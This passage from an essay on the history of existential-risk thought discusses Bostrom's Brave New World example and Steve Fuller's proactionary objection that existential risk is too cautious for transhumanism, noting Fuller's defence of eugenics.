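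Even the idea of a catastrophe without extinction has a source outside transhumanism. Bostrom's example was *Brave New World*, by Julian Huxley's brother Aldous. The novel satirizes a society that breeds people in bottles for their place in life, much as Haldane's readers might have feared. A person can regard that society as a permanent disaster because its rulers have taken away human freedom, without thinking that its citizens should have become posthuman.

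### Fuller's opposite complaint

The sociologist Steve Fuller, who is sympathetic to transhumanism, thinks existential risk is too cautious an idea to belong to it. In *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014), he and Veronika Lipińska defended the proactionary principle, More's alternative to the precautionary principle. A precautionary regulator stops a new technology until its makers can show that it is safe, while a proactionary one also counts what people lose by waiting and lets them take more chances. Fuller and Lipińska regard taking risks as a large part of what makes us human, and they want society to compensate people when experiments go wrong. On this view, a philosopher who puts preventing disaster first has given up much of what made transhumanism attractive.

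Compensation works for a failed medical trial because someone survives to pay it and someone, if only a relative, survives to receive it, but extinction would leave no one to do either. Fuller's principle therefore suits what Bostrom called endurable risks better than existential ones, and Bostrom could accept it for the endurable ones.

The complaint is more useful as historical evidence. If existential risk were only transhumanism under another name, it would be odd for someone with Fuller's outlook to dislike it so much. His book also complicates the argument about eugenics, because one chapter is an open attempt to recover eugenics as a science. Fuller defends the word "eugenics", which Bostrom avoids, while asking people to worry less about catastrophe.
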